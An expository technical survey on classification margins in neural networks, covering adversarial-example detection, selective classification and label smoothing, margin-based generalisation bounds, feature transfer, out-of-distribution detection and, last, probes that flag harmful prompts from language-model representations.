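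For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate $L$ by attacking each incoming image themselves. Let $q$ be the image's margin and $q'$ the same class's margin after this second attack, so that $q'$ is negative if the prediction changes. Their simpler detector estimates $L$ as $(q - q')/(\sqrt2\varepsilon)$ and rejects the image if $q + q' \le \sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. With this estimate, the right-hand side equals $q - q'$ and the condition reduces to $q' \le 0$, so the detector rejects an image exactly when the second attack changes its prediction.

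A perfect search for a differently classified image within $\varepsilon$ would catch every successful attack, because the original clean image is one. False alarms are clean images whose own predictions can be changed within $\varepsilon$, so their number depends heavily on the network. With a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the detector rejected 30% of clean images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 93% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet, it rejected 3% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 25% at $\varepsilon = 1$, although a perturbation of length 1 changes each colour value of such an image by less than one level out of 255 on average. A more elaborate version of the detector rejected 94% of clean images with VGG16 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32%.

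### Ordinary changes to an image

Most changes to an image come from cameras and file formats and not from attackers. If such a change moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$, the prediction can change only if

$$\hat m \le \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Kalita and Singh turn this into a guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant. They apply six mild changes to each image in a calibration set and record $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for the change that moves its logits most. With 999 images and a chosen error level of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. For a new image from the same source, there is at most a 5% chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the six changes still alters its prediction. The method needs no labels, and the bound held in all 84 runs.

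The 5% is a share of all images, not just those with margins above the threshold. If only a tenth of images had margins that large, the guarantee would allow up to half of their predictions to change.

The same inequality suggests why the stability of a prediction adds little information about whether the prediction is right. Stability depends on the margin, which is already known, and on the size of $\Delta$. Kalita and Singh found that, among images with similar margins, the size of $\Delta$ predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. For the four pretrained networks, a score based on stability under the six changes had an average AUROC of 0.819 for finding errors, compared with 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.876 for confidence. The stability score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

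### Knowing when to abstain

A selective classifier makes a prediction when its score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise, perhaps passing the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and its risk is the error rate among them. The risk at a given coverage depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network makes ten predictions and two are wrong. If the two errors have the lowest scores, it can accept the other eight at zero risk. If one error has the highest score, the risk is at least 20% at a coverage of 50%, and any threshold that excludes that error rejects every input.

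The best possible order ranks predictions by their odds of being right. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use this to explain when confidence and the logit margin work well. If the top probability $p_1$ equals the true chance that the prediction is right on each input, the odds are $p_1/(1-p_1)$, so ranking by confidence is optimal. If nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up, $1 - p_1$ is close to $p_2$, and the odds are close to

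$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\hat m}$$

Ranking by margin is then optimal too. For example, if the class probabilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the odds for the top class are 9, while $e^{\hat m}$, the ratio of the top two probabilities, is 10. The approximation gets worse when many classes are plausible.

The first condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. Ranking by margin does not require the confidences to be on the right scale. Heng and Soh report that margin generally outperformed confidence in their experiments. Kalita and Singh found almost no difference, so the choice between the two probably matters less than how the network was trained.

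### Why label smoothing disturbs the order

Label smoothing often improves accuracy and can improve calibration, but makes selective classification worse. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, along with a network that labels every pixel in street photographs. Within each task and architecture, they varied only the smoothing strength, $\alpha$.

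Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks accepted nearly every image, but raised it when they were more selective, and stronger smoothing raised it further. To reach 1% error on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image. In one street scene, networks with and without smoothing both misclassified part of the pavement as road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident in that prediction.

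The harm must come from inputs that the network fits poorly, because smoothing doesn't change the order of the targets. If $\pi_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an input, smoothing replaces it with $(1-\alpha)\pi_k + \alpha/K$, which increases with $\pi_k$. A network that matched these targets on every input would therefore rank its predictions as well as before.

Xia and colleagues explain it by comparing gradients. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - \pi_k$. With smoothing, it is $p_k - (1-\alpha)\pi_k - \alpha/K$. The difference is the extra pressure from smoothing:

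$$\alpha\Big(\pi_k - \frac1K\Big)$$

A positive value pushes the logit down. For the predicted class, $\pi_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, so smoothing pushes down hardest on the predictions most likely to be right. Suppose the model is equally confident about two images, with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the first prediction has a 95% chance of being right, the value for its largest logit is 0.085. If the second has a 30% chance, the value is 0.02.

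By subtraction, smoothing narrows the predicted margin with a pressure of $\alpha(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$, where 1 is the predicted class and 2 the runner-up. If the runner-up is the correct class, this pressure is negative, so smoothing widens the margin of a wrong prediction relative to plain cross-entropy. *MaxSup* (2025) expresses the same idea as a penalty of $\alpha$ times the gap between the correct class's logit and the average logit. When the prediction is wrong, this penalty pushes down the correct class's logit, which is already too low.

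Measurements on new images support the explanation. At the same level of confidence, the largest logit in a smoothed ResNet-50 tended to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Without smoothing, there was little difference.

If poor fit is the cause, unfamiliar images should make the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then accepted the most confident 10% of predictions.

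| Smoothing strength $\alpha$ | Sketches accepted | Error rate, accepted photographs | Error rate, accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

Label smoothing led the network to accept more sketches and misclassify a larger share of them, even though it lowered the error rate on the whole mixture. It may also explain why some very accurate public ImageNet models are surprisingly bad at ranking their own errors, since many of them were trained with it.

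### Repairing the order after training

The order can be repaired without retraining. Cattelan and Silva proposed a form of logit normalisation in 2024 that applies only when the network is in use, unlike the version that changes the training loss. It subtracts the average logit from every logit to give a vector $v$, then replaces confidence with the score

$$\frac{\max_k v_k}{\big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\big)^{1/p}}$$

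Choosing the best value of $p$ requires held-out labelled images. Xia and colleagues found that the method greatly improved selective classification in networks trained with label smoothing but did little for those trained without it. A network trained with label smoothing can therefore keep its gain in accuracy and still rank its predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong.

Their explanation is that the score uses information that confidence and the margin ignore. The logits (4, 1, 1) and (6, 3, 3) have the same margin, 3, and the same confidence, 0.91. Dividing the largest logit by the vector's Euclidean length gives 0.94 for the first and 0.82 for the second. At equal confidence, a higher largest logit gives a lower score, and in smoothed networks a higher largest logit is a sign of error.

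The explanation is only approximate, because subtracting the average logit first would make these two vectors identical. In Xia and colleagues' networks, the average logit was already close to zero, so subtracting it had little effect. They report that the largest positive logits dominate both scores in practice.

### Ranking errors on shifted data

Sketches are an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes stay the same. Heng and Soh focus on this problem in tests that include CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Their scores compare an input's distance in feature space from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. They also combine these distances with scores based on logits, and report that their methods consistently outperformed existing ones. The distance scores require training errors, so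 they can't be used with a network that classifies every training example correctly.

Checking whether predictions stay the same under mild changes can also help when the shift makes confidence misleading. Kalita and Singh found that their stability score beat the logit margin on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, with larger gains where networks were more overconfident. But the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift absent when they fitted the method, so users would need to know in advance what kind to expect.

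## Does stronger class separation make features more useful?

Stronger class separation usually makes features better for recognising the classes a network was trained on, but worse for other tasks. Large training margins also partly predict accuracy on new examples, though less reliably than early results suggested. Tight clusters help detect inputs that belong to none of the training classes only if those inputs fall outside the clusters.

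### A bound on the error for new examples

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a limit on a network's test error that depends on its training margins. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives a simplified form:

$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; \hat R_\gamma + \frac{\prod_\ell \lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a chosen margin, $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the $n$ training examples with a true margin below $\gamma$, and $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ is the largest factor by which layer $\ell$ can stretch a vector. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the second term, but more examples then have a true margin below $\gamma$.

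*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that dividing the margin by the product of the layer norms is essential. Otherwise, scaling up the last layer would make the second term almost vanish, and the bound on test error would be tiny for any network that fits its training set, even one that had memorised random labels.

The normalised bound is valid but very loose. Its fuller form, still without logarithmic factors, replaces the second term with

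$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_\ell \lVert W_\ell\rVert\,\Big(\sum_\ell \Big(\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert_{2,1}}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest input and $\lVert W\rVert_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with an orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix. Every layer norm is 1, but each ratio in the sum is 100, so the last factor is about 3,160. With inputs of length 10 and 50,000 training examples, the whole term is about $141/\gamma$.

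The margin would therefore have to exceed 141 for the bound to fall below 1. But this network is 1-Lipschitz, and two inputs of length 10 are at most 20 apart, so two examples from different classes cannot both have margins above about 14. At that margin, it would take about five million examples to bring the bound below 1. In ordinary networks, the product of the norms also overestimates the true Lipschitz constant, which loosens the bound further.

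A loose bound can still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both real and random labels, and found that the bound rose and fell with the actual gap between training and test error. They report that normalising the margins was critical to this predictive power.

### Predicting the generalisation gap

Jiang and colleagues set out to predict a network's generalisation gap, which is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy, without using any test data from that network. They wanted an accurate estimate rather than a guarantee.

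For every correctly classified training image, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary with the second-highest-scoring class, both at the input and at three hidden layers. They divided each distance by the spread of the representations at that layer, then summarised the distances at each layer with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and upper and lower limits that exclude outliers. They predicted the gap with a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

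They fitted the regression on 90% of a pool of trained networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The table gives the share of the variation in the gap that each version explained in the held-out networks.

| Information used | 216 nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 statistics | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same, without dividing by the spread | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
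| The same, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Best single statistic at each layer | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Bartlett and colleagues' output margins | 0.70 | – | – |

Dividing by the spread helped modestly in all three pools, but using the whole distribution of margins mattered more. The smallest margin in a training set comes from one example, which may be mislabelled or unusual, while the quartiles reflect thousands of examples.

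Measuring margins at several layers is useful because they can change in opposite directions. In the earlier comparison of three CIFAR-10 networks, the most accurate network had larger margins at the hidden layers than the least accurate one, but slightly smaller margins at the input.

The predictor needs a pool of similar networks with known test accuracy before it can make any prediction. It also predicts the gap between training and test accuracy rather than test accuracy itself, and a network with a small gap can still be inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues used heavy weight decay to produce small gaps in some networks, which lowered their training accuracy, and test accuracy in the CIFAR-100 pool went as low as 12%.

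In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 networks of one architecture to tell cars from birds, varying only the scale of the initial weights. They then sorted each network's normalised training margins and measured the area under the resulting curve. When results were averaged over groups of ten networks, a larger area went with a lower test error, but the averages hide the scatter between individual networks. Larger initial weights also went with both smaller margins and higher error, so the margins may partly reflect the initialisation.

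In another experiment, once a network classified all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly, they gradually discarded images from the training set. Keeping only the 200 images with the smallest margins did not harm test accuracy in a network that performed well. The images with the smallest margins differed from run to run.

### Where margin predictors fail

Results from one family of networks may not carry over to others. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 proposed generalization measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with systematically varied settings. Some measures were promising, but others failed surprisingly.

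In experiments with small images and networks of modest depth, Mouton (2024), *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that in many cases larger margins did not correlate strongly with lower test error.

One reason is that the nearest boundary may lie in a direction in which real data never vary. Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 when $x_1 + 10x_2$ is positive, and every real input has $x_2 = 0$. The input (1, 0) is about 0.1 from the boundary, but the shortest path runs almost entirely along $x_2$. Along $x_1$, the only direction in which real inputs differ, the distance is 1. An attacker can exploit the shorter distance, but it doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary test data.

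Mouton therefore restricted the search for the boundary to an approximation of the region the data occupy. This constrained margin generally predicted test performance better than all other margin measures, and it beat other recent predictors on a public benchmark. *When Quantum Meets AI* counts margin-based measures among the strongest predictors of generalisation. Mouton's results suggest that how well they predict it depends heavily on which margin one measures.

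Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, tested how well a single trained ResNet-50 could reproduce Feldman and Zhang's ranking of CIFAR-100 training images by memorisation score. This score is the difference between how often networks classify an image correctly when it is in their training set and when it is not. A high score means that networks learn little about the image from the other training images. Feldman and Zhang had estimated the scores by training 4,000 networks.

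The logit margin had a rank correlation of −0.66 with the scores, compared with −0.51 for confidence, so memorised images tend to have smaller margins. But the margin identified only 18 of the 500 most memorised images, where about five would be expected by chance. The network classified every training image correctly, so it may have given many memorised images large margins too.

Torkamani and colleagues' own measure compares how well an image's class covers the image's position in logit space with how well the whole training set covers it. At its best setting, the measure had a correlation of −0.76 and found 88 of the 500. But at the smallest scale they tried, its correlation was slightly weaker than the logit margin's.

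### Nine losses and eight new tasks

Engineers often reuse a network trained on a large dataset for a task with different classes. The method that takes the least compute is to keep the features fixed and train only a new linear classifier on them. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the losses that give the best accuracy on the original task also give the best features for this kind of reuse.

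They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. Besides ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, logit normalisation and squared error, these were:

- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question;
- dropout, which randomly sets some features to zero during training;
- extra weight decay on the last layer;
- a logit penalty, which adds a multiple of the logits' squared length to the loss;
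- cosine softmax, which fixes the lengths of features and weight vectors but adds no margin.

The table lists them in order of class separation, the index $R^2$ that compares distances within classes with distances overall, and gives accuracies as percentages. Food, Cars and Pets are three of the eight new tasks. They require networks to distinguish dishes, car models, and breeds of cat and dog, respectively. The last column gives the average accuracy over all eight tasks after fine-tuning (further training of the entire network).

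| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Food, fixed features | Cars, fixed features | Pets, fixed features | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
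| Extra weight decay | 0.572 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Every alternative to cross-entropy except squared error gave a statistically significant improvement in ImageNet accuracy. Yet cross-entropy, which separated classes the least, had the best fixed features for most of the new tasks. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93. The results were similar when Kornblith and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, and when they repeated the experiment with another architecture.

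The losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so this comparison does not show that separation is responsible. A better-controlled test used only cosine softmax and varied its temperature $\tau$, which divides the cosines before the softmax. With 1,000 classes, the correct logit must exceed the others by about 11.5 to give a probability of 0.99, assuming the others are all equal. This requires a cosine gap of only 0.115 at $\tau = 0.01$, but 0.92 at $\tau = 0.08$. The larger gap is close to the maximum that the simplex arrangement allows, so the features of each class have to cluster much more tightly.

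Raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.24 to 0.77 and lowered accuracy on Cars from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% but had levelled off by $\tau = 0.04$. Beyond that point, greater class separation made the features worse for other tasks without improving ImageNet accuracy.

### What a tight cluster discards

A network can cluster a class tightly only by giving its members similar features. Suppose the original task puts all sports cars in one class, so it doesn't require telling their makers apart, but the new task does. If every sports car had the same features, a classifier using those features could do no better than guess the maker. Real clusters have some width, so some information about the maker survives, but the differences between makers become small and hard to distinguish from other variation.

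This explanation predicts that separation should help when the new task has the same classes, and Kornblith and colleagues found that it does. They discarded each network's last layer and trained a new one to classify the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. Cross-entropy's features now performed worst, and those with more separation did substantially better. The more separated features had specialised in the original classes without overfitting the original images.

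The same is partly true of the Pets task, since 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Slightly higher separation helped there, and label smoothing beat cross-entropy by 0.9 points.

Evidence is mixed on whether class separation helps models learn new classes from only a few examples. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which regularisation that increased separation improved accuracy, and another in which a negative margin reduced separation and also improved accuracy. Their own experiments used moderately sized networks and datasets. A larger dataset with more classes might already include the classes in many later tasks, and separation could then help.

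Fine-tuning removes most of the difference between losses. Average accuracy across the eight tasks varied by 1.3 points, and the 0.2-point difference between the best loss and cross-entropy was not statistically significant. The exception was SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 63.4%.

The losses have so little effect after fine-tuning because they mainly change the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared representations layer by layer and found that networks trained with different losses were very similar through the first two-thirds of their depth. Fine-tuning changes the later layers substantially, so it can restore distinctions that the earlier layers still carry.

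### Detecting inputs from unknown classes

A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even a photograph of something it has never seen. An out-of-distribution detector tries to reject such inputs. Many detectors use the clusters directly. They compute the mean feature $\mu_c$ of each training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the spread within classes, then measure the Mahalanobis distance from a new feature $h$ to each class:

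$$d_c = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The detector rejects inputs that are far from every class. Tight clusters help because the detector divides each deviation by the class's spread. A deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance in a direction where the class has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 1.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the variance of an input's distances to the classes. A familiar input is close to one class and far from all the others, so this variance is high. An unfamiliar input is often at a similar distance from all of them. MahaVar therefore adds a multiple of the variance to the familiarity score.

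The ideal case shows what the variance measures. Suppose the class means have length 1 and form a simplex, the feature also has length 1, and distances are ordinary squared distances. If $\rho$ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means, the variance over $K$ classes is

$$\frac{4\rho}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, two inputs can have the same cosine of 0.8 to their nearest class means, and so the same squared distance of 0.4, but different variances. If the first feature lies entirely in the space spanned by the class means, $\rho$ is 1 and the variance is 0.44. If the part of the second feature that is not along its nearest class mean is orthogonal to that space, $\rho$ is 0.64 and the variance is 0.28.

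Kim and Yoon found that familiar inputs had a higher average $\rho$ than unfamiliar ones in all 22 network and dataset combinations that had at least as many feature dimensions as classes. The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that detectors wrongly accept when set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, averaged over three networks. Mahalanobis++ is the distance score that MahaVar extends.

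| Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (similar to ImageNet) | 83 | 78 | 76 |
| NINCO (similar to ImageNet) | 74 | 62 | 59 |
| iNaturalist | 52 | 22 | 16 |
| Textures | 62 | 35 | 36 |
| OpenImage-O | 62 | 39 | 37 |

Most of the gain over confidence comes from the distances, and the variance adds a little more. The variance alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.60. It also helps less when there are more classes than feature dimensions. A vision transformer with 768 dimensions gained only 0.3 points of AUROC on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the other two networks gained about 1.2. In 768 dimensions, 1,000 class means cannot form a full simplex, and they can span the entire feature space, in which case every feature has a $\rho$ of 1.

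### When clusters hide unfamiliar inputs

Collapse on the training set does not determine where the features of unfamiliar inputs lie. Kim and Yoon prove that familiar inputs have the higher variance if an unfamiliar feature is nearly at right angles to every class mean. With perfectly tight clusters and class means of length 1, the cosine of each of these angles must be below $1/\sqrt{K-1}$ in absolute value, where $K$ is the number of classes. This allows angles between about 71° and 109° for ten classes, but only angles within 1.8° of a right angle for 1,000 classes. They can drop this condition only by assuming that familiar features always lie in the space of the class means, which they describe as an idealised limit.

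Tight clusters can make it impossible to detect unknown inputs. A network trained to recognise dogs may learn to ignore the differences between breeds, a loss of detail that also harms transfer. If it then gives an unknown breed the same features as a familiar one, no score based on those features can distinguish them.

The high acceptance rates for images similar to ImageNet fit this explanation but don't prove it, because those images are difficult for every detector and Kim and Yoon did not vary how tightly the network packed its classes.

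### Safety probes on language models

Class separation that is strong on training data can also weaken when the same classes appear in a new setting. Sim and Park (2026) studied this in *Geometry-Lite* with safety probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal representations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones before the model responds. They used nine open-weight models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from seven safety benchmarks.

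At each layer, they took the model's representation at the end of the prompt and computed its margin in several ways. One method subtracted the distance to the average harmless prompt from the distance to the average harmful prompt. Another fitted a linear boundary to the labelled prompts with logistic regression. For each method, a final classifier combined summaries of the margins across layers.

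They tested how the probes handle a new benchmark by training them on six benchmarks and testing them on the seventh. They measured separation as the gap between the average margins of harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the variation within each group. On the training benchmarks, the optimised boundary separated the two groups about 2.6 times as strongly as the class means did.

The table compares the methods by AUROC, which measures how well each one ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Sim and Park labeled three benchmarks as hard before comparing any methods.

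| Measurement | Class means | Optimised boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, training benchmarks | 1.05 | 2.80 |
| Separation, hard benchmark held out | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, new prompts from the training benchmarks | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| AUROC, any benchmark held out | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| AUROC, hard benchmark held out | 0.837 | 0.825 |

The optimised boundary lost about 70% of its separation on the hard benchmarks, while the line between the class means lost about 5%. This can happen when the boundary relies on a quirk in how people wrote the training prompts. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along one feature with a standard deviation of 1, and the quirk makes them differ by 0.4 along a second feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear boundary relies heavily on the second feature because it varies so little, and reaches a separation of 4.5. The line between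 the class means depends mostly on the first feature and reaches only 2.1. On a new benchmark without the quirk, the boundary's separation falls to 0.9 and that of the line between the means to 2.0.

The practical difference was much smaller than the fall in separation suggests. On the hard benchmarks, AUROC was only 0.012 higher for the class means than for the boundary. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the class means caught 37.5% of harmful ones, compared with 33.8% for the boundary.

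Which method did better also depended on the benchmark. In a related comparison, Sim and Park combined scores from every layer directly. The version based on class means did better on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations (0.877 against 0.799), but worse on DoNotAnswer (0.868 against 0.933). Both versions averaged 0.889 across the seven held-out benchmarks.
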